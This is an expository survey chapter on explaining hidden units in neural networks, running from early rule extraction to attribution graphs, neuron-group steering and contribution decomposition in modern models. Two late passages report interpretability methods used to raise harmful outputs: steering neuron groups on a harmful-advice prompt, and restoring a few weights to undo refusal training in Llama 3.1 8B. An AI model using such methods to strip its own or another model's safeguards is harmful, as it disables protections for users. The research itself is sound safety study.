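Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, start from the possible rules and ask which one the unit's weights resemble most. They represent each rule by a template, a set of ideal weights with one adjustable size, p. If the inputs are −1 or +1, the template for "at least M of N" has N weights of +p or −p, zeros for all the other inputs, and a bias of

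(1 + N − 2M) × p

A weight of −p means the condition negates the input. For AND with two inputs, M and N are both 2, so the bias is −p. For OR with two inputs, M is 1 and the bias is +p.

For each template, Alexander and Mozer calculate the value of p that brings it closest to the unit's real weights and bias:

p = (sum of the N chosen weights' sizes + c × bias) / (N + c²), where c = 1 + N − 2M

They then choose the template with the smallest squared distance. Dividing that distance by the squared length of the real weights and bias gives an extraction error, which shows how well the rule fits. For example, suppose a unit has weights of 4.4, 3.6 and 0.5 and a bias of −4.2. Four templates are worth trying:

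| Template | Best p | Extraction error |
|---|---|---|
| First input alone | 4.40 | 61% |
| Both of the first two inputs | 4.07 | 1% |
| At least 2 of all three inputs | 2.83 | 52% |
| All three inputs | 2.41 | 19% |

The unit is therefore closest to "first AND second", and the small third weight drops out.

Alexander proved that only a few templates can be the nearest. For each N, the method needs to consider only the N largest weights, and only templates whose bias isn't opposite in sign to the unit's real bias. A unit with 20 inputs could compute more than 46 billion rules of this kind, but the method tests only 110. It also uses no training data, whereas Towell and Shavlik check their groups of weights against the training examples.

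The following table compares the accuracy of the networks and the extracted rules on test data:

| Task | Network | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| MONK's problems 1 and 2 | 100% | 100% |
| MONK's problem 3 | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Promoters | 94.2% | 87.6% |
| Party of members of Congress, from their votes | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 95.8% | 95.2% |

The MONK's problems are artificial tests with 432 possible examples, each described by six features. In the second problem, an example belongs to the class if exactly two of the six features have their first listed value. Stating this with only AND and OR takes 15 rules with six conditions each. The template method found one hidden unit that detected whether at least two features had their first value, and another that detected whether at least three did. The output unit required the first hidden unit to be active and the second to be inactive.

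On promoters, the method produced a single rule, which requires at least 5 of 13 letters to be in the right places. This rule is much easier to read than Towell and Shavlik's rules, but it is several percentage points less accurate than the 93–96% that Alexander and Mozer report for those rules.

Alexander and Mozer take the almost identical accuracies for votes and breast cancer as a sign that the rules capture much of the network's computation. This is plausible but not certain, because a network and a set of rules can have similar accuracies while making different errors. With two parties, a network that misclassifies 4.3% of members and rules that misclassify 4.1% could disagree about as many as 8.4% of them if their errors didn't overlap.

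A unit can fit a template well without behaving like the rule. If we recode the senders in our opening example from 0 and 1 to −1 and +1, both units have weights of 1 and 1, and their biases become −1 and +1. These match the templates for AND and OR with an extraction error of zero. But p is only 1, so the AND unit's output ranges from 0.047 to 0.731. Alexander and Mozer therefore also check the size of p. For the simple logic problems on which the method worked perfectly, p averaged between 2.72 and 6.15.

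### Listing the reasons for one decision

A bank that turns down a loan application has to give the applicant reasons based on that person's data. *A neural network with expert system functionality* (Levey, 1992), a patent application for the company HNC, describes a way to produce these reasons. Its example network has 13 inputs that describe the applicant, three hidden units and one output unit, with activations between −1 and +1.

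The method finds each input's contribution to the decision by replacing the inputs, one at a time, with a default value for "unknown", typically the average. Inputs that support the decision get positive contributions, and those that weaken it get negative ones. Levey scales the contributions so that the largest is 100 and lists them as supporting, weakening or insignificant. In the loan example in the granted version of the patent, *Neural network having expert system functionality*, the threshold for significance is 20.

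The method also calculates whether the known values settle the decision, whatever the missing values turn out to be. It does this by finding the lowest and highest contribution that each unknown input could make. For a decision to approve, it then measures how much further the lowest possible output would fall if each known input became unknown. These are the results for seven of the eleven known inputs of one applicant, whom the network approved and who later repaid the loan:

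| Input | Contribution to the decision | Contribution to settling it |
|---|---|---|
| No accounts opened in the last 18 months | +100 | 65.6 |
| No accounts currently 30 days overdue | +49.8 | 100 |
| No accounts ever 60 days overdue | +34.9 | 44.7 |
| No accounts ever 90 days overdue | +24.0 | 25.8 |
| One bank credit card | +18.8 | 78.0 |
| Two recent enquiries into credit history | −6.7 | 96.3 |
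| 25 months in the credit agency's files | −49.7 | 3.3 |

The two enquiries were insignificant by the first measure but ranked as the second most important input by the other. This is probably because two is close to the average, so replacing it with the average changes little, whereas an unknown number could be high enough to threaten the approval.

The second measure is never negative, because knowing a value can only narrow the range of possible outputs. Our earlier tanh unit had contributions of +1.8, +1.2 and −1.5 and an output of 0.762. If we didn't know the third activation, it could be as high as 1, which would make its contribution −3.0 and the output −0.462. Knowing that the activation is 0.5 therefore raises the lowest possible output by 1.224, even though the connection suppresses the unit. An explanation has to make clear which of the two measures it reports, since "this input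 was important" could mean either.

The method can shorten the list by removing the least important inputs, as long as the remaining ones still determine the decision. For this applicant, it could drop only the time in the credit files, so the minimal explanation still had ten conditions.

Levey also uses these calculations to extract general rules. One rule is to approve an applicant with few new accounts, few accounts now overdue, a low percentage of accounts ever overdue, a medium number of active accounts, many bank cards and a long time in the same job, whatever the other seven inputs are. The search tries only one low, one medium and one high value for each numerical input, plus "unknown", so the rule may not hold for every value that a reader would call "low". With 13 inputs, this allows about 67 million combinations, though the search doesn't have to follow every one to the end.

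Listing the reasons for one decision takes much less calculation. The loan network has 42 weights, but updating the output after changing one input uses only six of them, three from that input to the hidden units and three from the hidden units to the output. The same calculation can explain a hidden unit if we treat the unit's output as the decision. However, the list applies only to one case. Levey points out that the same input value can support one applicant's approval and weaken another's.

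### Reading a unit from its cases

Some explanations use data to describe when a unit is active. *Visual Neural Decomposition to Explain Multivariate Data Sets* trains a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units to predict a chosen variable, such as the amount of timing error in a computer chip. It then plots the examples that activate a hidden unit, using one axis for each input variable and ordering the axes based on the unit's weights.

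Hidden units are easier to connect with a high prediction because the method scales all variables from 0 to 1 and gives the output no bias. The prediction can therefore be high only if at least one hidden unit with a positive outgoing weight is active.

Different hidden units may capture different causes. If chips show large timing errors when they are hot or when their voltage is low, one unit could be active for the hot chips and another for the low-voltage chips. A plot of all the faulty chips together would mix the two groups.

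Showing the cases lets a reader see the range of temperatures, which a rule would reduce to "hot". But the cases may also share a feature that the unit doesn't use. If the same machine tested all the hot chips, the machine's number would look important even if its weight were zero. Ordering the axes by weight helps a reader distinguish the features the unit uses from those the cases happen to share. The method uses the network as a tool for understanding the data, so the network doesn't need to be as accurate as possible.

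### Exact rules for binarised units

In a binarised neural network, weights and hidden activations can only be −1 or +1, which saves memory and computation on small devices. *A Sugeno Integral View of Binarized Neural Network Inference* (Baaj and Prade, 2026) shows that each hidden unit in such a network is exactly equivalent to a set of rules.

Each input either matches its weight and contributes +1, or doesn't match and contributes −1. With n inputs, the sum of the contributions is therefore 2 × matches − n. If the unit turns on when this sum is at least θ, the number of matches that it needs is

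τ = (θ + n) / 2, rounded up

In Baaj and Prade's example, a unit has the weights +1, +1, −1 and +1 and a threshold of 0, so it is on when at least two of its four inputs match the signs of their weights. This gives six rules, one for each pair of inputs, such as "if the first input is +1 and the third is −1, the unit is on". With the inputs +1, −1, +1 and −1, only the first matches, so the unit is off. Changing the second input to +1 adds a second match and turns the unit on. The rules can therefore also be used to find the smallest change that would reverse the result.

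The Sugeno integral of the title comes from decision theory, where it combines scores on several criteria into one. It uses a function μ, called a capacity, that gives the importance of every set of criteria:

S(x) = the maximum over all sets A of min(μ(A), the lowest score in A)

An overall score is high if every score in some important set of criteria is high. For a binarised unit, the scores are 1 or 0, and the importance μ(A) of a set A is 1 if A contains at least τ of the conditions that match the weights and 0 otherwise. The smallest sets with an importance of 1 are the minimal rules. For Towell and Shavlik's unit that needs at least two of A, C and F, they would be the pairs {A, C}, {A, F} and {C, F}.

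These rules carry over exactly from one hidden layer to the next. The first layer is an exception because its inputs are often real numbers, such as pixel values, which have to be encoded first. An exact set of rules can also be very long. For example, a unit that needs 30 matches out of 60 has about 10¹⁷ minimal rules. They can be summarized as "at least 30 of these 60", but few readers would learn much from that, and none of the 60 conditions matters more than another because all the weights have the same size.

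### What near-binary activations make possible

If every sending unit has an activation of 0 or 1, each connection contributes either its full weight or nothing. The receiving unit then has a finite number of possible net inputs, and we can check a rule against all of them using only the weights and the bias. Fu's method, MofN and the templates all rely on hidden activations being close to 0 or 1.

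The rules fail in two ways when activations are graded. Suppose both senders to the AND unit in our opening example have activations of 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, both count as on, so the rule predicts that the unit is on too. But each connection contributes only 1.2, so the net input is −0.6 and the output is 0.354. The actual condition is that the two activations add up to more than 1.5, so a strong sender can make up for a weaker one, which the word "AND" doesn't convey.

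Small errors can also build up in later layers. Suppose three such AND units feed another sigmoid unit with a bias of −3 through weights of 4. If we treat the AND units as 0 or 1, the later unit computes OR, because one contribution of 4 outweighs the bias. Now suppose each AND unit has only one of its two senders on. All three are off according to their rules, but each outputs 0.269 and contributes 1.08. Together they contribute 3.23, so the later unit's net input is 0.23 and its output is 0.557, which makes it on even though none of the conditions in its rule is true.

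One remedy is to make the network more binary. Towell and Shavlik used a sigmoid at least five times as steep when they retrained the biases. In our example, a sigmoid five times as steep would change the AND unit's output from 0.269 to 0.007 with one sender on, and from 0.731 to 0.993 with both on. The later unit would then stay off, as its rule predicts. In some of their tests, Alexander and Mozer added a penalty during training for hidden activations far from binary. Both changes make the rules more faithful to the altered network, but not necessarily to the original one.

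Calling a sender "on" is less useful with ReLU activations, which have no upper limit. With weights of 2 and a bias of −3, two senders with activations of 1 are both needed to turn the unit on, but a single sender with an activation of 2 is enough. The same weights and bias behave like AND for some inputs and like OR for others. A faithful explanation therefore has to include the size of the senders' activations or cover only a particular range of inputs. For units in large language models, researchers now often have another language model describe them in ordinary words instead.

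## How are contributions used to explain units in large modern networks?

Fu's mushroom network had 63 hidden units, and their inputs were all mushroom features that a reader could name. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studies Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model that also accepts images. It has 34 layers with 10,240 hidden units each, or 348,160 in all. The model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each hidden unit has a separate activation for every token. A 20-token prompt therefore produces almost seven million activations.

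The units are also harder to describe one at a time. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that hidden units in language models often respond to several unrelated concepts. If a unit is active for both legal terms and French verbs, a reader learns little from a rule with the condition "this unit is on".

The inputs to a hidden unit have no names either. Hidden units are in blocks called MLPs, and between blocks the model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which has 2,560 numbers in Gemma 3 4B. Every block takes this list as input and adds its output to it, so an incoming weight multiplies a number that combines the outputs of all the earlier blocks. Attention blocks also copy information from one token to another, so part of that number may come from hidden units that were active on a token several words earlier.

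The rule extraction methods of the early 1990s need near-binary activations and sending units with known meanings, and large language models have neither. Researchers now either replace the hidden units with ones that are easier to interpret, or keep the original units and trace their contributions back to the words of the prompt and forward to the possible answers.

### Building an attribution graph

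Attribution graphs usually rely on readable replacements. The procedure comes from Ameisen and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues adapted it to models that process images. It has five steps:

1. Train a transcoder to imitate each MLP block.
2. Run the model on one prompt and record which transcoder features are active at each token.
3. Freeze the other nonlinear parts of the model at their values for that prompt.
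4. Calculate each edge as the sending feature's activation times an effective weight.
5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

A transcoder is a small network with one hidden layer, whose units are the features. Its encoder calculates the features from the block's input, and its decoder turns them into an imitation of the block's output:

features = ReLU(encoder weights × input + bias)

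imitated output = decoder weights × features + bias

The transcoders that Yang and colleagues trained have 163,840 features per block, 16 times the number of hidden units they replace. For each token, the transcoder keeps the 48 largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. Having many features but few active at once encourages each feature to stand for a single concept.

The transcoder's output never exactly matches the block's real output, so Yang and colleagues subtract the first from the second and add the difference to the graph as an error node. This node contributes to later features like any other node, but nothing explains what it represents.

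Step 3 deals with attention and normalisation, which both depend on the prompt. An attention block calculates a pattern that determines how much to copy from each token to each other token, and normalisation rescales the residual stream according to its size. Once the attention pattern and the scaling factor are fixed, the route from one feature to a later one consists only of multiplication and addition, so we can reduce it to a single number, the effective weight.

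Suppose that for every 1.0 of activation, the sending feature adds 0.5 to the first number in the residual stream and −1.0 to the second. The receiving feature's encoder weights for these two numbers are 2.0 and −0.5, so the products are 1.0 and 0.5, and their sum is 1.5. If normalisation divides the stream by 2 on this prompt, the effective weight is 0.75, and a sender with an activation of 4 adds 3.0 to the receiver's input. On another prompt, where normalisation divides by 3, the effective weight is 0.5 and the same activation adds only 2.0. An effective weight, unlike an ordinary weight, therefore depends on the prompt.

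The edges and bias terms still add up to a feature's net input. But because the attention patterns and normalisation are frozen, the edges omit any effect a feature has by changing them, as Hanna and Ameisen point out.

### Pruning and reading the graph

Yang and colleagues start from up to ten possible next tokens that together have a probability of at least 95%. They keep the most influential nodes until these carry 80% of the total influence on the output, and keep edges until these carry 98%. If five nodes had 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the influence, they would keep the first three. The pruned graphs usually contain fewer than 2,000 features.

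In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) report that a graph for a short factual prompt still has 600 to 5,000 features, and cite an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one. For each feature, the reader looks at the texts or images that activate it most strongly and at the tokens whose scores it directly raises or lowers. The reader then groups features with similar roles and adds up the edges between the groups.

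Hanna and Ameisen used this procedure to study how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an". Given the words "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model continues with "an". In its graph, features for accounting promote features for the word "accountant", which in turn promote features that raise the score of "an". The choice between "a" and "an" therefore depends on a noun that the model has not yet produced.

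Hanna and Ameisen tested this explanation by changing the features. Setting the features for the upcoming noun to zero made the correct article less likely, but only in sentences that needed "an", the rarer article. In sentences where a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. They then changed the noun features again while holding all other features fixed, and the effects were much weaker. Much of the influence must therefore pass through the intermediate features, as the graph indicates.

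Yang and colleagues give an example involving suppression, in which Gemma 3 may describe a hand with six fingers as having five. In the graph, features for hands strongly promote features for "five", while visual features for "six" fall to about the level of those for unrelated numbers. The model has features that can count objects in a picture, but the association between hands and five outweighs them. This is a plausible account of one error, which the researchers reached by labelling and grouping features manually.

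### Grouping features by their responses

A single prompt can suggest the wrong label for a feature. Birardi and Paulo describe a feature in Gemma 2 2B that peaked on the word "is" in "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", so it looked like a detector for "is". On five other prompts it also peaked on "the" and "as", each time shortly before the word "capital", which the feature was promoting.

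Probe prompting automates this kind of check. A language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, and fixed rules assign each feature a role based on where it is most active. A feature may detect one word or a family of related words, respond to a relation such as "containing", or promote an upcoming word. Features with the same role and name form a group. On the Dallas prompt, the method placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "Say (Austin)". Those groups carried 53% of the influence from the prompt to the answer. In a published graph that people had labelled by hand, 21 features in five groups carried 30%.

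Birardi and Paulo then tested whether the groups do what their labels imply. They weakened the features for one city, state and capital, strengthened those for another, and checked whether the model's answer changed to the second capital. They did the same for authors of books, founders of companies and painters, in 44,596 runs altogether. The controls were random features from the same layers, and the most influential features in the graph, chosen without regard to their labels. These are the percentages of pairs in which the answer changed as intended:

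| Subject | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Company founders | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

These figures are optimistic because Birardi and Paulo tried several combinations of groups and strengths for each pair and counted the best one, though they also gave the controls repeated attempts. The comparison with the most influential features is more informative. In a separate test with Dallas as the target, such features had more influence than the labelled groups but redirected the answer from only 6 of 49 other states, compared with 40 for the labelled groups. A large total contribution was therefore not enough to change the answer as intended.

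### Describing what promotes a neuron and what it promotes

Probe prompting sorts features by when they are active, whereas Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, sort the model's original hidden units by their contributions, without transcoders. Their earlier work found that a few ordinary neurons can account for an answer about as compactly as the features of a sparse dictionary.

ADAG traces contributions with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that also freezes the attention patterns. Where the model multiplies two signals, each gets half the credit, as in the LRP-half rule for gates. ADAG keeps a neuron in the graph if its contribution exceeds 0.5% of the total score of the five most likely next tokens.

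Each remaining neuron then gets two lists of signed numbers for each prompt:

input attribution of a token = token's input × slope of the neuron's activation

output contribution to an answer = neuron's activation × slope of the answer's score

The first list shows which words of the prompt promoted or suppressed the neuron, and the second shows which answers the neuron promoted or suppressed. Unlike an incoming weight, both lists refer to things a reader can recognise, even when many unnamed units lie between those things and the neuron.

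The text that activates a neuron is often far from the token where the neuron peaks. Arora and colleagues traced the strongest activations of 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B back to the text. The eight preceding tokens explained the neurons well only in the first three layers. Neurons also affect predictions at later positions: more than half of the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a predicted token was at an earlier position than the one where the model made the prediction. These measurements exclude the start-of-text marker, which receives most of the attribution in later layers.

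#### Keeping promoters and suppressors apart

To group neurons, ADAG compares their lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites. It sets negative similarities to zero and combines the two values with a harmonic mean:

similarity = 2 × input similarity × output similarity / (input similarity + output similarity)

Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.3 get a score of 0.45, while an ordinary average would give 0.6. If their output similarity is −0.8, the score is 0. This matters because neurons that respond to the same words often have opposite effects on the answer. If a group contained such neurons, their effects would cancel, and nobody could describe the group as promoting or suppressing anything.

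ADAG averages these scores over all prompts where both neurons appear, then groups the neurons with a standard clustering method. Arora and colleagues tested it on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" With 64 groups, practically no pair of neurons in the same group had opposite effects on every answer. When they used k-means, a common clustering method, on the combined lists, 10.3% of such pairs did, and the groups were far more uneven in size. ADAG's groups still overlap considerably. Their silhouette score was 0.19, compared with 0.02 for k-means, where 1 would mean perfectly separate groups.

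#### Writing and scoring the descriptions

For input attributions, one language model receives the prompts with the most important words marked and writes a description. A second model receives only this description and the unmarked prompts, and predicts the attribution of every word. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. For output contributions, the explaining model receives each answer's contribution, scaled to between −10 and 10. In a separate call, a language model predicts these numbers from the description alone. A description that swaps the answers the unit promotes with those it suppresses therefore gets a negative score.

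Arora and colleagues compared the results with an expert's descriptions of eight groups that people had assembled by hand for the Dallas question:

| | Expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input attributions | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Output contributions | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The comparison favours the language model, because it wrote 20 descriptions of each group and the researchers kept the one with the best score. The averages also don't show how much the results varied from group to group. For the inputs of the group that promotes "Austin", the language model's description scored 0.437 and the expert's scored 0.665.

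A further model condenses the two descriptions into a label of a few words, but these labels are not very stable. Group 3 has the label "not[western southern capitals]" in the list of steering results but "not[Arkansas Wisconsin]" in the list of descriptions. Both labels identify the group as a suppressor, but a reader would draw different conclusions about what it suppresses.

#### Testing the descriptions by steering

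Steering means changing the activations of a group of neurons and observing the output. Llama 3.1 8B normally answers the Dallas question with "Austin", with 96.5% probability. Setting the group "Dallas Texas" to zero reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing the group "capital city first token" changed the answer to "Texas", with 93.4% probability. Removing the suppressing group "not[southern capitals]" raised "Austin" to 98.4%. Most other groups had little effect when removed alone.

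The same suppressing group has a different effect on a question whose answer is Atlanta. Removing groups that concern other states, such as Massachusetts or Florida, leaves the probability of "Atlanta" at about 34% and "Georgia" at about 63%. Removing "not[southern capitals]" lowers "Atlanta" to 26.6% and raises "Georgia" to 72.3%, although removing a group that suppresses "Atlanta" should raise its probability. The group probably suppresses both answers, but "Georgia" more strongly, so it helps "Atlanta" in relative terms. Detecting this requires comparing the group's contributions to both scores, as with the earlier "cat" and "dog" scores.

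Arora and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen3 32B, a model with about four times as many parameters. They also applied ADAG to a prompt about leftover pills that sometimes makes Llama 3.1 8B give harmful medical advice. Other researchers had found the prompt, together with 150 variants whose success rates range from 0% to 88.5%. ADAG sorted the neurons involved into 20 groups. Arora and colleagues then removed each group or doubled its activations while the model produced 50 replies to the original prompt. Without either change, 28% of the replies were harmful. The table shows the correlation between each group's contribution and the success rate across the variants.

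| Group | Neurons | Correlation | Harmful replies, group removed | Harmful replies, group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups support the method. Only 13 neurons, which respond to the word "pills", hold back most of the harmful replies, and 23 neurons that respond to the word "ridiculous" encourage them. (Removing the first group also made 21% of the replies incoherent, up from 5%.)

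For the other three, removal had the opposite effect from what the correlation suggests. "Medication safety deflection" sounds like a safeguard, and its contribution is larger on prompts that fail to elicit harmful replies, yet removing it eliminated those replies. Part of the mismatch may arise because ADAG traced the contributions to the first token of the reply, while the harm depends on everything that follows. In these cases, the label would have misled anyone using it to make the model safer.

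### Decomposing contributions in image networks

Melander and colleagues presented CODEC, short for contribution decomposition, at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Using its first stage, they found that many active channels in ResNet-50 barely affect the network's classifications. The later stages look for channels whose contributions occur together.

For each image, CODEC uses integrated gradients, with ten steps along the path, to calculate every hidden unit's contribution to the score of the network's top class. One of the two versions that Melander and colleagues derive is the same as conductance. CODEC then adds up the contributions at all positions in a channel to get one number per channel and image. One can also add up the positive and negative contributions separately. In early layers, channels that strongly promote the top class in some parts of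 an image also strongly suppress it in others. In later layers the two amounts become less and less related, so a channel's total is more informative about its role.

The resulting table of channels by images is much like the one that Shultz and Elman analysed with principal components. CODEC uses a sparse autoencoder instead. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input, whereas a transcoder learns to reproduce another block's output. It is sparse if only a few of its hidden units are active for each input. In CODEC, each of these hidden units stands for a mode, a set of channels that contribute together:

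reconstructed contributions = sum of (loading of a mode × channel weights of that mode)

The loading shows how strongly a mode is present in an image. If a mode has weights of 2 and 1 for two channels and a loading of 1.5, it accounts for contributions of 3 and 1.5 from those channels. The encoder sets every loading below a threshold to zero, and training reduces the squared difference between the real and reconstructed contributions. Unlike principal components, the modes do not have to be at right angles to each other and can outnumber the channels. Melander and colleagues used three times as many modes as channels, so a mode can specialise in a few kinds of image.

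Melander and colleagues left the negative contributions out of the decomposition, so the modes in these analyses describe only positive contributions. A mode for "panda" can show which channels together raise the panda score, but not which ones lower it.

#### Contributions compared with activations

Melander and colleagues trained a second set of autoencoders on activations. These explained 84% of the variance in their data, and the autoencoders trained on contributions explained 85%, so a poorer fit cannot account for the differences described below.

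Although the autoencoders never received the class labels, the contribution modes corresponded to particular classes more closely than single channels did, and more closely than the activation modes did, especially in the middle layers. A mode can represent features rather than a whole object. One mode in the seventh block that was strongly linked to violins responded to shiny wood and hands, including in images of other classes.

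Removing channels provided a stronger test. Melander and colleagues took the two modes most closely linked to the class "black widow" and removed the 2% of channels with the largest weights in those modes. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while other classes were largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise black widows and little else. In tests on other classes, contribution modes again identified the necessary channels more reliably than activation modes, and removing fewer channels was enough to stop the network recognising a class. This advantage rose steeply between the sixth and seventh of the network's 16 blocks.

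The results on ViT-B, an image model with attention blocks, were weaker. Removing an entire MLP block there lowers performance by only about 10%, since the residual stream carries most of the information past it. But the contrast between activation and contribution modes was more striking. Activation modes matched the classes better, yet in the deeper half of the model, removing the residual-stream channels they identified hurt other classes more than the intended one. Some channels that are highly active for a class therefore seem to work against it, and a description based on activations would wrongly present them as supporting it.

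Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to networks that predict the responses of cells in the retina. The hidden units of these networks resemble recorded neurons that were not used in training, so a mode serves as a prediction about which real cells act together. No experiment has yet tested this prediction.

Contributions take longer to compute than activations. For 50,000 images, integrated gradients took about 4.1 hours and activation × slope took 1.3 hours. Melander and colleagues timed the same calculation at about eight seconds per input on a language model with 5.44 billion parameters, but they did not decompose the results into modes.

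### Learning which parts matter

ADAG and CODEC both estimate contributions from slopes, which may not match the effect of actually changing a component. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn the importance of each component from many such changes. A component can be a single hidden unit, a whole block or a connection between blocks.

Each training step uses a prompt and an altered version with a different correct answer. The method picks a random budget k, the number of components to keep, and calculates how far to keep each one:

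share kept = σ(score + c)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and c is a constant that makes the shares add up to the budget k. A component with a share of 0.7 outputs 70% of its normal value plus 30% of its value on the altered prompt. Training adjusts the scores so that the model's output still favors the original answer. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives shares of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Each share grows with the budget, so the components kept at a small budget are also kept at larger ones, which is why the method is named after nested dolls.

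The scores rank components but have no meaningful zero. Adding 10 to all of them would change nothing, because c would fall by 10. A low score can therefore belong to a component that does nothing or to one that suppresses the answer, whereas a signed contribution is zero in the first case and negative in the second.

Arora and colleagues compared Matryoshka Attribution with gradient methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of tasks and language models. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked components, from 0.1% to 100% of them, and replaces the rest with their values on altered prompts. It then measures how strongly the model still prefers the original answer, as a fraction of the full model's preference. On the official leaderboard for ranking connections, Matryoshka Attribution scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. In the researchers' own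 tests, it also beat every other method they tried, including integrated gradients, at ranking both connections and whole blocks.

A selection that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the selected parts push the output toward the answer much more strongly than the full model does, probably because the selection leaves out components that suppress the answer. Such a selection is an incomplete explanation of the full model, since the suppressors help determine the model's actual confidence.

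Arora and colleagues recognise that the measure can exceed 1 and gives most weight to large selections. They therefore added a second measure, which counts how often the original answer still wins and gives more weight to small selections. Matryoshka Attribution has a clear advantage over gradients under the first definition of importance, but only a modest one under the second, where it was sometimes ahead of integrated gradients and sometimes slightly behind, depending on the kind of component. The rankings from the weaker gradient methods differed from the learned rankings mainly on MLP blocks, which contain the hidden units, and much less on attention.

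The same procedure can rank weights. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They treated each row of the weight matrices, such as the incoming weights of one hidden unit, as a component. Each row's share determined how its values from before and after that training were mixed. They trained the scores with a reward for settings in which the model stopped refusing.

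Restoring the 1% of weights ranked highest by the learned ranking to their earlier values raised the model's score on a test of harmful answers from 2.6 to 84.0. Its score on mathematics problems fell from 81.0 to 79.5, and its score on following instructions fell from 74.7 to 71.7. When a method related to integrated gradients chose the 1%, the harmfulness score reached only 59.5, and the score on following instructions fell to 47.5. The learned ranking so separated refusal from the model's other abilities much better, but it doesn't describe what any of the selected hidden units respond to.

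## When do contribution explanations mislead, and how can they be checked?

An explanation based on the contributions to a hidden unit can be wrong, even though those contributions and the bias always add up to the unit's net input. As we have seen, all of a tanh unit's signs can be flipped without changing what the network does, and a saturated unit hardly responds to a further large contribution. Other errors come from patterns in the data, from connections the explanation leaves out, and from the words people use to describe the contributions.

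### Inputs that only cancel noise

Suppose a unit without a bias has two inputs, with weights of 1 and −1. The first input is a signal plus noise, and the second is the same noise alone, so the unit recovers the signal by subtracting. If the signal is 2 and the noise is 3, the inputs are 5 and 3, the contributions are +5 and −3, and the net input is 2. The second input carries no information about the signal, but a reader would probably take its negative contribution as evidence against whatever the unit detects. If the noise were −3 instead, the contributions would be −1 and +3, so the input that contains the signal would seem to suppress the unit and the noise would seem to promote it.

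Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) give this example in *Learning how to explain neural networks* and point out that the direction of the best weights depends largely on the noise. If the second input picked up the noise at double strength, the best weights would be 1 and −0.5, even though the signal had not changed.

Their remedy uses data to measure how much each input varies together with the unit's net input z (leaving out the bias):

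pattern of input i = covariance of xᵢ and z / variance of z

share of input i = wᵢ × pattern of input i × z

In the example, the first input rises by 1 on average when z rises by 1, so its pattern is 1. The second input doesn't vary with z, so its pattern is 0. The shares are therefore 2 and 0. They still add up to z, because the products of each input's weight and pattern always sum to 1.

For ReLU units, Kindermans and colleagues calculate a separate pattern using only the inputs that turn the unit on. A ReLU discards negative net inputs, so its weights only have to cancel the noise present when the unit is active.

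They tested both versions on VGG-16, an image classifier. In one test, they subtracted the estimated signal from each unit's input and checked how well a linear formula could still predict the net input from the remainder. In the higher layers, assuming the signal lies along the weights did little better than choosing a random direction. The learned patterns captured much more of the signal.

In another test, they divided images into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced each patch with its average colour, starting with the patches that had the largest shares. The classifier's confidence fell fastest, by a wide margin, when they used the ReLU patterns to set the order. The simpler pattern solves the two-input example exactly but did worse here than ordinary weight × input, so a method that is right for a single linear unit can evidently do badly on a deep network.

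The original contributions of +5 and −3 accurately describe the unit's arithmetic, since the net input would be 5 without the second input. The patterns instead indicate where the information about the result comes from. They also depend on the data. If the noise in the two inputs stopped matching, perhaps because a sensor had failed, the second input would distort the output even though its share was 0.

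### Terms left off the list

A list of a unit's largest contributions can mislead when many small ones are left out. For example, a tanh unit without a bias might receive one contribution of +3 and two hundred of −0.01. The list would contain only the +3, because every other contribution is 300 times smaller, and from it we would predict an output of tanh(3) = 0.995. But the small contributions add up to −2, so the net input is 1 and the output is 0.762. We would therefore wrongly predict that the output exceeds a cut-off of 0.9.

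Making the list longer may not help much. The absolute sizes of the contributions add up to 5, so a list covering 80% of that total would have to include the large contribution and 100 of the small ones. The output predicted from that list would still be tanh(2) = 0.964.

Reporting the remainder is shorter and more accurate, for example "+3 from one connection, and −2 from 200 others of −0.01 each". Its positive and negative parts should be given separately, as with an input that reaches the output by several routes. Showing the output predicted from the listed terms next to the real one also helps.

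Another approach is to train networks with few connections, so there is less for an explanation to leave out. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this with small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every weight matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero.

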